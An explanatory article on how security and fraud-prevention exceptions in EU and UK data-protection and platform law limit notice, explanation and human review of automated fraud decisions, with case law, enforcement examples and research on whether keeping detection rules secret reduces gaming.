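# How security and fraud-prevention exceptions shield automated systems from scrutiny

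## What are security and fraud exceptions?

A security exception is a clause that lifts a legal duty because security, safety or fraud prevention is at stake. The duty may be to explain a decision, disclose information, ask for permission or involve a human. These exceptions appear in data-protection law, in rules for online platforms, banks and welfare offices, and in newer laws that require AI developers to publish information about their models. They matter most when software makes the decision, because the person affected then knows little beyond what the law requires someone to tell them.

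In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman sells second-hand cameras on an online marketplace under her own name. In one week she moves house, logs in from a new laptop, changes the bank account for her payouts and sells three expensive lenses. The marketplace's software matches this pattern against past frauds, gives her account a high risk score and closes it. The company emails her that it has detected "suspicious activity". She is a false positive, an innocent person flagged by a detection system, and nothing in the email helps her prove it.

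In the European Union, the marketplace would normally need a lawful ground for using her data. It would have to warn her before closing her account and give its reasons in writing. If she asked, it would have to give her the data it holds on her and explain how the software reached its result. If she objected, a person with the power to reverse the closure would have to review her case. The duties about data and human review come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which calls the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data the "controller". The duties to give notice and reasons come from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), the platform-to-business regulation, which protects sellers who reach their customers through online platforms. The GDPR protects only human beings, so a limited company in her place could rely only on the platform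 regulation.

### Which exception lifts which duty

The marketplace does not need her consent to score her. Consent is one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data in Article 6 of the GDPR. Another, in Article 6(1)(f), is legitimate interest, which allows processing that is necessary for a lawful interest unless the person's rights outweigh that interest. Lawyers split this into a three-part test of purpose, necessity and balance. The article does not mention fraud, but Recital 47 counts processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a legitimate interest. Recital 49 does the same for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network and information security, such as blocking unauthorised access or stopping an attack that floods a server with traffic.

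Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles, in which the legislature explains its reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals are not binding and cannot extend an article beyond its wording. Recital 47 therefore helps the marketplace argue that it has a legitimate interest. It does not settle whether the marketplace needed these particular data about this seller, or whether its interests outweigh hers.

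Notice and reasons follow different rules. Under Article 4 of the platform regulation, a platform that restricts or suspends a seller's offers must send written reasons no later than the moment the measure takes effect. If it ends her whole account, the reasons must reach her at least 30 days earlier. The United Kingdom kept the duty after leaving the EU, in an article headed *Restriction, suspension and termination*. The 30 days fall away if another law obliges the platform to act sooner, if an imperative reason in national law permits immediate termination, or if the platform can demonstrate that the seller has repeatedly broken its terms. The reasons themselves fall away if a law forbids the platform to reveal the facts, or, again, if repeated breaches led to the termination. Article 4 has no general exception for suspected fraud, so a marketplace that wants to stay silent must fit its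 suspicion into one of these cases. (The Digital Services Act, the EU's wider law on online platforms, gives users in general a similar notice, which it calls a statement of reasons, when a platform removes their content or restricts their account.)

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to learn that automated decision-making has taken place and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15(4) sets a limit, since the copy of a person's data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, such as a buyer who reported a seller or a firm whose trade secret the copy would expose. Recital 63 names trade secrets and adds that weighing them should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads the case law the same way, though he warns that selective disclosure may leave people too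 little to check a result for bias or error. He also describes a Swedish case that shows what "meaningful" requires. In March 2022 the country's data protection authority fined the payments company Klarna over its privacy notice. The notice listed the types of data used in automated credit and fraud decisions, but the authority also wanted it to state the circumstances that always lead to a refusal.

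Article 22 covers the human. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one with legal or similarly serious effects, made without a human who really weighs the case. An employee who approves whatever the software proposes, with no criteria for judging it and no authority to depart from it, does not count, as Mike shows from national rulings. The article permits such decisions in three cases:

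- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The exception for decisions authorised by law can cover fraud prevention. Recital 71 gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion, and ensuring the security and reliability of a service, as examples of what a law may authorise. A marketplace cannot give itself that authorisation. Dan Cooper and colleagues at the law firm Covington point out in Privacy Laws & Business (2025) that legitimate interest can justify scoring the seller but is not an exception to the ban on closing her account without human involvement.

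Article 22(3) guarantees a human reviewer, a chance to state one's view and a right to contest the decision, but only where the controller relies on contract or consent. For decisions authorised by law, the text requires only "suitable measures". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose readings of EU law bind national courts, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA, that these measures must include at least the same three rights. An anti-fraud law therefore cannot leave out the human reviewer.

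Article 23 is the broadest exception, allowing the EU or a member state to pass laws that restrict most of a person's GDPR rights for aims that include national security, public security, the detection of crime and the protection of other people. The restriction must respect the essence of those rights and be necessary and proportionate, and the law must specify details such as its purposes, the data it covers and its safeguards against abuse. A company can rely only on a law that uses Article 23, not on the article itself.

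| Duty | Wording of the exception | Who decides that it applies | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for consent | Processing "necessary for the purposes of the legitimate interests" of the controller or a third party, unless the person's rights override them (GDPR, Article 6(1)(f); recitals 47 and 49) | The platform | Data protection authority, courts |
| Give 30 days' notice | Legal obligation, imperative reason in national law, or repeated breaches (platform regulation, Article 4) | The platform, which must be able to demonstrate the breaches | The platform's own complaints process, courts |
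| Give written reasons | Legal duty not to reveal the facts, or repeated breaches that led to termination (platform regulation, Article 4) | The platform, unless a law imposes silence | The platform's own complaints process, courts |
| Give access to data and logic | No adverse effect on the rights and freedoms of others (GDPR, Article 15(4); recital 63) | The platform, at first | Data protection authority, courts |
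| Provide a human who can reverse the decision | Decision "authorised by Union or Member State law" with suitable safeguards (GDPR, Article 22(2)(b); recital 71) | The legislature | Courts, including the CJEU |
| Any of the GDPR duties above except the need for a lawful ground | Necessary and proportionate restriction by law, for listed aims such as public security (GDPR, Article 23) | The legislature, then whoever applies the law | Courts, including the CJEU |

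### When a score counts as a decision

The protections around automated decisions apply only if there was a decision, and companies can dispute that. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to court.

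The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. For the third condition, it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. A score is therefore a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap. The agency would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one. They also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

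Suppose the marketplace had bought its risk score from an outside fraud-detection firm and closed nearly every account that scored high. By the same reasoning, the firm's score would be the decision, and the firm would owe the seller an explanation. This is an inference, because the judgment was about credit. Mike supports it by distinguishing simply not being picked for a transaction, which he thinks falls below the threshold, from being flagged or downranked, which changes a person's standing in a system and their later chances within it.

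In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing some of this text through the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and repeal provisions of the platform regulation. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. By March 2026 the member states seemed to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In June, the draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) of the Council, where the member states' governments sit, still included a smaller change. It would let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken it. This matters for the camera seller because the contract case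 is the one a marketplace can claim without any new law. The Council announced its final position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has settled its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two agree, the present rules apply.

### Why the exceptions exist and whom they protect

Fraud's victims include buyers who pay for cameras that never arrive and people whose stolen identities are used to open the accounts. If platforms had to ask a thief for consent, he could refuse, and if they had to warn him 30 days before closing his account, he would have a month to empty it. If someone had stolen the seller's password, the same abrupt closure would have protected her money.

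Secrecy needs a further justification, and the usual one is the gaming argument, the claim that explaining a detection system would teach offenders to evade it. This argument is stronger for some facts than for others. Someone who knows the exact sum that triggers a check can stay just below it, but telling the seller that her new bank account triggered an alert would mostly help her clear up the matter.

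Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which are distinct from security reasons even when both appear in the same refusal letter. In the SCHUFA case, the recorded reason was trade secrecy. A competitor who learned the weights could copy the product, which would harm the company but not make the public less safe.

### Four ways an exception can expand

Exception creep occurs when people use an exception for more purposes, more people or more information than its reason supports. It is hard to notice when those who invoke the exception also decide whether it applies.

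A marketplace that collects device identifiers to spot hijacked accounts could also use them to target advertising. The fraud sentence in recital 47 does not justify that, since it covers only what is strictly necessary to prevent fraud. The same recital names direct marketing as another possible legitimate interest, but the marketplace would have to justify the advertising separately, and Article 5 of the GDPR forbids further uses that are incompatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. A law can also group quite different aims in the same set of exceptions. The Council's October position lists cases in which websites need no consent for cookies, the small files that can recognise a returning visitor. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the list includes both securing the user's device and measuring audiences. Rudl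 expects this to bring fewer cookie banners but make tracking somewhat easier.

An exception justified for suspects can expand to cover everybody, as has happened in surveillance law. Cooper and colleagues summarise the CJEU's La Quadrature du Net judgment, which found that French and Belgian laws went beyond what was strictly necessary by making telecoms companies retain everyone's traffic and location data and submit it to automated analysis. The companies could be required to retain the data of defined groups, but everyone's only when there was a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security. A marketplace differs because it can hardly find fraudulent accounts without screening honest ones. But if it withholds reasons from every seller it removes, including those it removes for late deliveries, it applies a rule meant for fraudsters to people nobody suspects of fraud.

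A company may withhold all information about a system because one detail is sensitive, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account. It may even refuse to say whether a human looked at the case. Recital 63 is meant to prevent this kind of refusal. Redaction is a narrower tool that removes passages from a document before publication, whether or not the publisher marks the gaps.

Self-judging is one way these exceptions expand. In four of the table's six rows, the platform normally decides whether its own exception applies. An authority or a court usually steps in only after a complaint, which the seller has to write without the facts that would support it. The other kinds of expansion can then go unnoticed, because the company withholds the material that would reveal them. One remedy is closed review, in which a judge or another independent person inspects the full secret material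 without showing it to the other side. The Covington lawyers report that since the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet judgment of 2025, a controller that pleads trade secrets may have to hand them to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The Council's June draft covers another ground for refusal, access requests that the controller considers abusive. The controller would have to demonstrate the abuse, but it would still make the initial decision.

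## Does secrecy make fraud detection work better?

The gaming argument rests on a real weakness in fraud detection. A marketplace cannot observe fraud directly, so its software looks for signs that have accompanied fraud before, such as a new laptop or a changed bank account. Fraudsters who know the signs can avoid them and keep defrauding people. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

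*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes four ways to exploit a proxy. People can stay out of the system's reach, change their conduct, falsify what they report, or flood the system with misleading signals. Operators can respond by collecting more data, changing the model often, relying on facts that people can't easily change, or keeping the model secret.

One of their examples is Operation Pipeline, a project to catch drug couriers on American highways. Its guidelines told officers to look for a key ring with a single key, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns the list can clean the car and add some keys. Innocent drivers will not bother, because a short stop is only a minor inconvenience. Officers then catch fewer couriers, and a larger share of the people they stop are innocent. This is the gaming argument in its strongest form, because publishing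 the list harms the drivers whom openness should protect.

But Bambauer and Zarsky note that large drug operations already know more than innocent travellers about where their drivers run into trouble. American police must also explain their grounds for every arrest and most stops, so they can hardly rely on secrecy. They can instead use sniffer dogs or patrol bridges that couriers cannot avoid. Whether secrecy improves detection depends on who stays ignorant and how that ignorance harms them.

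### A model of gaming

Computer scientists have made the question precise. In the model of Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, an operator publishes a rule f, which gives every set of features either +1 (pass) or −1 (fail). A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). She chooses the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

A person gains 2 when her verdict changes from −1 to +1, so she changes her features only if she can reach a passing x′ with effort worth less than 2. The operator succeeds when the verdict on x′ matches the correct label for her original features x, because a fraudster who changes his account to pass is still a fraudster.

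An operator who can estimate what gaming costs people can allow for it in advance, for instance by raising the pass mark by the amount they would find worth faking. Hardt and colleagues proved that for a broad class of cost functions an operator can efficiently compute a rule close to the best possible. They tested the method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. For cost functions in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable, and they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. But they call secrecy "not a robust solution", since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the verdicts.

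### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when people have to make that inference. Each person in their model sees a sample of other people's features and verdicts, as a loan applicant might learn from friends, and derives an estimated rule g. She adjusts her features to g, but the operator judges her by f. Write err(f, g) for the share of people whom the operator then misjudges, and err(f, f) for the share it misjudges when everyone knows f. The price of opacity is the difference:

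err(f, g) − err(f, f).

If it is positive, the operator would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule. This can happen even when g is very close to f. People stop adjusting as soon as they expect to pass, so they gather just beyond where they think the line is, and a small mistake about its position can leave many of them on the wrong side.

Some people would get a different verdict if they had to guess the rule than if they knew it. Ghalme and colleagues show that the price of opacity is positive whenever this group is more than twice as large as the group that the published rule misjudges.

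Everyone in E passes when they know the rule and fails when they have to guess. The published rule would wrongly let through the undeserving members of E, so they cannot outnumber its errors. Suppose that the published rule misjudges 3% of people and secrecy changes the verdict for 8%. Secrecy then rightly stops at most 3% of people and wrongly stops at least 5%, so it raises the error rate by at least two percentage points.

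The researchers also tried this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site. When simulated borrowers had few examples to learn from, secrecy lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. Even when each of them had seen 4,096 examples, the loss was about four points. Borrowers with few connections on the site did worst, because they had the fewest examples. One user would have got her loan without changing anything, but most of the people she could learn from had been refused, so she made changes that got her refused.

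In the same paper, Ghalme and colleagues also constructed an artificial population in which secrecy clearly reduced errors, no matter how well people estimated the rule. The loan results are also limited as evidence about fraud. The researchers simulated the borrowers' reactions, treated the site's own credit grades as the truth, and used the same rule in both conditions, although it was designed for people who know it. An operator who could predict people's guesses about a secret rule could design a better one, but secrecy makes those guesses hard to predict.

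### When secrecy stops a fraudster

A small example shows what the result depends on. Suppose the marketplace lets an account trade once its trust score reaches 10. Passing is worth 1, and failing is worth 0 here instead of −1. An honest seller has a score of 9 and gives up 0.5 of that value for each point they add, perhaps in time spent gathering documents. A fraudster has a score of 4. The table gives the outcome when they know the threshold, when they believe it is 15, and when they believe it is 12.

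| Account | Knows it is 10 | Believes it is 15 | Believes it is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest seller at 9, paying 0.5 a point | Pays 0.5 and passes | Expects to pay 3, gives up | Expects to pay 1.5, gives up |
| Fraudster at 4, paying 0.5 a point | Expects to pay 3, gives up | Expects to pay 5.5, gives up | Expects to pay 4, gives up |
| Fraudster at 4, paying 0.1 a point | Pays 0.6 and passes | Expects to pay 1.1, gives up | Pays 0.8 and passes |

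If faking costs the fraudster as much as it costs the honest seller, he fails with or without secrecy, and secrecy only shuts out the seller. If faking is cheap, he gives up only when he guesses that the threshold is 14 or more, while she gives up once her guess reaches 11. Any guess from 11 up to just under 14 therefore keeps her out and lets him in. He could also guess too low and fail, but he can open another account and try again.

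Secrecy helps when signs of honesty are easy to fake, fraudsters guess badly and few honest people need the information in order to pass. The second condition is the hardest to maintain, because a ring with a thousand accounts can learn from a thousand verdicts, while the camera seller gets only one. The operator partly controls the first condition, since it can give more weight to signs that are hard to fake.

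### Which facts help an evader

"Disclosure" can mean anything from a copy of one person's data to the full source code. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that blanket claims about gaming ignore these differences. They argue that people can usually game a system only by changing the behaviour its features record, which requires knowing which features count and roughly how the system combines them. The table applies their reasoning to the marketplace.

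| Information | Use to an honest seller | Use to an evader |
|---|---|---|
| Her own data | She can correct mistakes | Little, unless it reveals a hidden detection method |
| The rule she allegedly broke | She can answer the accusation | Little, though he learns which conduct attracted attention |
| What the score predicts | She can question whether it measures fraud at all | Almost none, since he cannot change it |
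| The features used | She can explain an unusual pattern | Some, if the features are cheap to change |
| Exact thresholds and weights | She can see how far she falls short | A lot, since he can stay just inside the limit |
| The code and trained model | An expert can test them for errors | Potentially the most, since he can rehearse in private until he passes |

The outcome a score predicts is the easiest item to publish and one of the most revealing. Cofone and Strandburg illustrate this with software for parole decisions. The parole board wants to know whether a prisoner would commit a violent crime, but the software predicts whether the police would arrest him again. Prisoners cannot exploit this information, and publishing it lets the public debate whether rearrest is a fair substitute for violent crime. Similarly, a marketplace could disclose whether its score predicts confirmed fraud,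 disputed payments or merely the closures its staff made in the past.

Whether to disclose a list of features is less clear-cut, since a fraudster learns something from it too. But the list alone does not show how much each feature matters or how the features interact, and a fraudster may have to change several at once. Cofone and Strandburg point to Canadian banks, which disclose how they assess mortgage risk without visible gaming, because applicants cannot easily fake income, employment or savings. Some reactions to disclosure are welcome, as when a borrower learns that late payments count against her, starts paying on time and becomes a better risk.

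Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that transparency should also cover the data used to train a system. Outsiders could then better judge whether the system learned from a biased sample, and in most cases fraudsters would learn little about how to avoid detection. Exact thresholds and similarly precise details, such as the timestamps one court allowed a company to withhold, are the best candidates for secrecy.

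### What happened after disclosure

Field evidence confirms that people game the rules they know. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research by Camacho and Conover on Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who could join a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

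The three economists then measured the effect in an experiment in Kenya, and report their latest results in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, as digital lenders do to set credit limits. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. The researchers varied how much they told participants about the decision rule. Disclosure reduced the performance of standard rules by 23%, and that of rules designed to anticipate manipulation by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 percentage points).

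The second figure supports Hardt and colleagues, because an operator who prepares for disclosure loses much less from it. The operator still loses something, though, and a professional fraudster might do more damage than the participants, who were ordinary phone users earning small rewards. Participants found it harder to change how many messages they received than how many they sent, and complicated patterns were harder to shift than simple averages.

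People can infer secret rules from the decisions they produce. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) simulates a money launderer who sees which accounts get frozen, infers the secret threshold, and then splits up his payments and makes them less often. The detection score fell by 13.7% under a fixed threshold and by 1.2% under a policy that strongly rewarded early detection. The launderer received no explanation in either case, so the difference came from the design of the policy.

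Cybersecurity offers a test of full publication because many security teams publish the rules that trigger alerts on suspicious computer activity, along with the exceptions they add to reduce false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that the gaps these exceptions create persist, but its data include no attackers and so cannot show whether anyone has used them. It also cites an experiment by Uetz and colleagues, who found that attackers could evade nearly half of a set of widely used rules in a real company network. Evading published rules is therefore feasible, but none of these studies followed real fraudsters before and after a platform explained its decisions, so the size of the effect on fraud is still unknown.

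### Why fraud detection has no secret key

Security engineers have long distrusted secret designs. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret. Modern cryptographers follow this principle because a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design, and because open designs let outsiders find flaws. Relying on a secret design is dismissively called "security through obscurity", a term Björkegren and colleagues apply to companies that hide their decision rules. They warn that people may work out a secret rule anyway, and that the system can then fail at an unexpected moment.

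The principle does not fully apply to fraud detection. A good cipher stays secure when everything but its key is public, because the key is too long to guess. A fraud rule relies on correlations, and publishing a correlation can destroy it. The closest equivalent to a key is the rule's threshold, but an evader can narrow down that single number with a few test accounts. The principle also does not cover information that is harmful in itself, which is the concern about publishing dangerous AI capabilities.

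Still, operators can borrow the idea of keeping only the replaceable part secret, by publishing the kinds of evidence they use and continually changing the weights. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system in use in online retail that keeps changing how much weight it gives each fraud indicator because fraudsters adapt, and reports that losses fell after the system was introduced. Random checks work similarly, since a fraudster who knows that the marketplace inspects one account in fifty still cannot tell whether it will inspect his.

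### The mistakes an operator cannot see

So far we have considered how many fraudsters escape. But because fraud is rare, even a small error rate produces many false positives. For example, a platform might have 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its software might catch 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flag 0.5% of the innocent ones.

- Correct flags: 95% of 100,000 = 95,000.
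- Wrong flags: 0.5% of 99,900,000 = 499,500.
- Share of flagged accounts that are innocent: 499,500 ÷ 594,500 = about 84%.

The platform could truthfully say that its software catches 95% of fraud and clears 99.5% of honest users, although five out of six people it flags have done nothing wrong. For even half of its flags to be correct, it would have to cut the error rate among innocent accounts from 0.5% to below about 0.1%. Most of the mistakes do little harm if the software only sends flagged accounts to a careful human reviewer, but if it closes them, nearly half a million innocent people lose their accounts.

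Secrecy makes it hard for the platform to notice such mistakes. It can learn of a missed fraudster when a buyer complains or a bank reverses a payment, but an honest seller whose account is closed can no longer make the sales that would have cleared her. In the platform's records, she looks the same as a fraudster it caught. If staff count every closure as fraud prevented, they will report 594,500 cases, more than six times the true number. Software trained on those records will learn to repeat the mistakes.

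The seller is best placed to correct the record, but she needs to know which signals to explain. Cofone and Strandburg argue that an operator with weak proxies has both the most to fear from gaming and the most to hide, and that the gaming argument gives it a respectable reason for secrecy. They do not accuse operators in general of bad faith, but they think courts and regulators should ask for specifics, including whether the operator could reduce gaming without secrecy.

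As a rough illustration, suppose the platform starts telling people which signals led to a flag. One in twenty of the fraudsters it used to catch (4,750) now escapes, and one in ten of the innocent people it flagged (49,950) can now clear their names. The platform would then correct more than ten wrongful closures for each additional fraudster who gets away.

A platform might still reasonably prefer secrecy if one fraudster does more harm than ten wrongful closures, and a fraudster who robs hundreds of buyers may well do so. The price of opacity leaves this out because it counts every misjudged person equally. But to make this case, the platform needs to know how many innocent people it flags, and it cannot learn that from closures nobody can contest. It would have to give reasons to a random sample of the people it flags, or have independent reviewers fully investigate some of the cases.

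## How far has "legitimate interest" been stretched for security and fraud?

A marketplace that scores its sellers for fraud usually relies on legitimate interest, and is the first to assess whether that ground applies. Companies have used the same ground for much more than checking suspicious orders. Their success has depended mainly on how closely regulators examined whether they needed the data.

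### The three-part test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national data protection authorities, publishes their shared interpretation of the GDPR. Under its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, whose final version is dated 10 November, a company must meet three conditions, which it has to check and document before it starts processing personal data.

1. It pursues an interest of its own or of a third party that is lawful, clearly stated and present, rather than speculative.
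2. It could not reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own. This depends on how much the processing affects them, what they could reasonably expect and which safeguards limit the harm.

Few companies fail the first condition. In 2024 the CJEU accepted that even a purely commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful, in a case about a Dutch tennis federation that sold its members' contact details to sponsors. McIntyre's *One-stop-shop Case Digest* (2026) reviews 62 cross-border decisions by national authorities and five binding decisions by the EDPB. In almost all of the national decisions, the companies cited interests that courts or regulators had already recognised.

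A company can count fraud victims as third parties in the legitimate interest test, but it must be able to say which third parties it means. The Worldcoin Foundation, which identifies people by scanning their irises, invoked the privacy of internet users in general. Bavaria's data protection authority replied that this was a public interest, which a private operator cannot assert.

*EDPB's damning digest*, from the trade publication PPC Land, describes a Swedish case in which a fraud check passed the legitimate interest test. A company had sent order details to an outside fraud-prevention service. It had a clear interest in doing so, because a seller who gives credit loses money when the buyer uses a false identity. Sending the details was also plausibly necessary, since nobody can assess an order without them, though the argument would weaken if the company also sent the buyer's browsing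 history. In weighing the company's interest against the buyers', the Swedish authority accepted that people who buy on credit can reasonably expect such a check. It objected that the privacy notice mentioned only "external resources" without naming the service, but called this a minor deficiency.

A Spanish hotel that used photographs of its guests to prevent fraud failed the second condition, necessity. Preventing fraud is also a lawful interest, but McIntyre reports that the authority did not find the photographs strictly necessary, because staff could check surnames and room numbers or ask for a signature. The authority therefore did not need to decide how much guests minded. In the same decision, it explained that a company normally cannot switch to legitimate interest after the event, because people who never learned which interest the company claimed had no chance to dispute it.

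The necessity test measures how much data a company uses, so a company can pass it while treating innocent people worse. In a Berlin decision in the same digest, a retailer required customers' phone numbers, partly so that it could call them about suspected fraud. The authority found this unnecessary because the retailer could block the suspicious transaction instead. Blocking protects the customer's phone number, but an honest customer might well prefer a call.

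### What the EDPB expects of a fraud check

The EDPB's draft guidelines, published for consultation in October 2024, required a company to specify which type of fraud it wanted to prevent and which data it needed to do so. A general reference to "combating fraud" in a privacy policy was not enough. The fraud also had to be of substantial importance, or the balance would probably favour the person whose data the company used.

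The draft similarly said that network security could not justify excessive processing, and the EDPB pointed to firewalls, virus scanners and spam filters that analyse the content of people's communications on a large scale. A company therefore could not assume that a tool was lawful just because it was defensive.

The final version still has separate sections on fraud prevention and network security, but the EDPB has relaxed the general test behind them. The draft did not let a company count safeguards that the GDPR already required, such as collecting no more data than necessary or answering access requests. Only safeguards beyond those requirements could help it pass the test. Wery (2026) explains in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* that the required safeguards now count, as do the benefits of the processing.

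Industry had asked for both changes. Ecommerce Europe, which represents online retailers, wanted the EDPB to consider positive effects such as detecting fraud attempts and closing security gaps early. The technology association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) objected to any obligation to go beyond what the GDPR strictly requires. Their position is defensible, because a safeguard reduces harm to people whether or not the law requires it. But a company can now use mere compliance with the law as an argument for processing more data.

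Wery points to another change that bears directly on self-judging. Authorities should not unduly replace a company's assessment with their own if the company acted reasonably. He thinks it remains unclear how far they may still go. If they defer too readily, a marketplace that documents its reasoning well could keep a weak justification, particularly since the sellers it affects rarely see that reasoning. Sellers, like anyone whose data a company processes under legitimate interest, can still object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds to continue.

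### Security as a reason to combine data

Large platforms may be tempted to cite security because almost any information about a person could help show whether an account is genuine. Facebook's owner, Meta, cited security in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, which the CJEU decided in July 2023.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited terms that let Facebook combine its users' data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites and apps without their voluntary consent. Meta defended the practice on several grounds, including network security. The CJEU agreed that security was a legitimate interest, but told the German court to determine whether, and to what extent, Meta needed data from outside Facebook to protect Facebook, and whether something less intrusive would work as well.

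The judges doubted Meta's argument that improving its product could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the data collection. On Meta's crime-prevention argument, they held that a commercial company cannot, as a rule, claim a legitimate interest in preventing or prosecuting crimes unrelated to its business.

No court answered the question about security. Meta withdrew its appeal in October 2024, after agreeing to give users more control over how it combined their data, and the prohibition became final. The arrangement still allowed Meta to combine data temporarily for security purposes, whatever a user had chosen.

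WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, shows how broadly a company can use the word "security". At first it relied on its contract with users rather than on legitimate interest. In 2018 it asked them to accept new terms, then claimed that it needed their data to perform the contract, including for "service improvement and security". The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU, was prepared to accept this. Other national authorities objected, and the EDPB overruled the Irish regulator in a binding decision.

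In January 2023 the Irish commission fined WhatsApp €5.5 million and gave it six months to comply. The finding covered security features in this broad sense but not what the commission called "IT security". WhatsApp changed its European privacy policy that July and named legitimate interest as its new ground. The ruling therefore ended its reliance on contract, but not necessarily the processing. Any processing that continued under the new ground became subject to a balancing test and to users' right to object, neither of which applies to processing that a contract requires.

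Other companies have extended a security measure from suspects to everyone. Worldcoin wanted to keep the iris codes of people who had closed their accounts, so that someone banned from an online service could not delete the account and return under a new identity. The Bavarian authority accepted that online services have a legitimate interest in keeping banned users out. But it wrote that Worldcoin's method placed every user "under general suspicion of being blocked", and that the foundation could instead ask the connected services whether a particular person was banned and delete everyone else's codes. McIntyre considers this one of the most detailed assessments of necessity in the decisions he read.

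A security measure can fail the legitimate-interest test because it is secret. The second-hand marketplace Vinted used "shadow blocking", which restricts a user's visibility without telling them. The Lithuanian authority accepted that blocking abusive users could serve the platform's security, but found that the hidden method failed on both necessity and balance. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that the authority also found the practice made it harder for people to exercise their GDPR rights. Vinted told Euronews (2024) that it "fundamentally disagrees" with the fine and would appeal. PPC Land reports that a regional court upheld the decision, holding that deliberate non-disclosure contradicts the GDPR's principles.

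Data collected by a security product can also be used for purposes unrelated to security. In a Czech case, an antivirus company replaced the names of about 100 million users with codes and shared their browsing histories with another company in its group, which used them for statistics and sold them on. The authority found that people who install software to protect their privacy could not expect this, and PPC Land notes that it treated the public outcry as evidence of their surprise.

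### Faces in shops

Facial recognition is the hardest use to justify as a legitimate interest, because a shop has to scan every customer to find the few it has banned. The shop also needs a second justification, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people except in listed cases, and legitimate interest is not one of them.

In 2020 the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona began scanning customers at some of its shops to detect people whom a criminal court had barred from entering. It argued that the system served the public interest in security and helped to enforce the court orders. When Mercadona asked to use it against two convicted offenders, judges in Barcelona held that it served the company's private interests instead. In July 2021, after Mercadona had stopped using the system, the Spanish data protection authority fined the chain €2.52 million. The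 authority found that no exception in Article 9 applied, and that the system treated every customer, including children, like a convicted offender.

Facewatch, a British company that supplies facial recognition to shops and alerts them when a person on a watchlist walks in, fared better. The UK data protection regulator investigated it after a complaint about its use in a chain of convenience stores. Facewatch agreed to changes, including limiting its watchlists to repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences. In March 2023 the regulator concluded that the company had a legitimate purpose in detecting and preventing crime, and closed the case.

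The Facewatch and Mercadona results are less contradictory than they look. British law makes an exception to its ban on biometric identification for preventing unlawful acts, while the Spanish authority found no national law that authorised Mercadona's system. Facewatch had also narrowed the group of people it was looking for. Both systems still scanned everyone who entered.

Australia has no legitimate interest ground, but the dispute over the hardware chain Bunnings raised the same issues. Between 2018 and 2021, Bunnings scanned customers' faces in more than 60 stores and compared them with a list of people it considered a risk, many because of violence or theft. It deleted non-matching scans within a fraction of a second. In November 2024, the Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had collected sensitive information without consent and that the intrusion was disproportionate.

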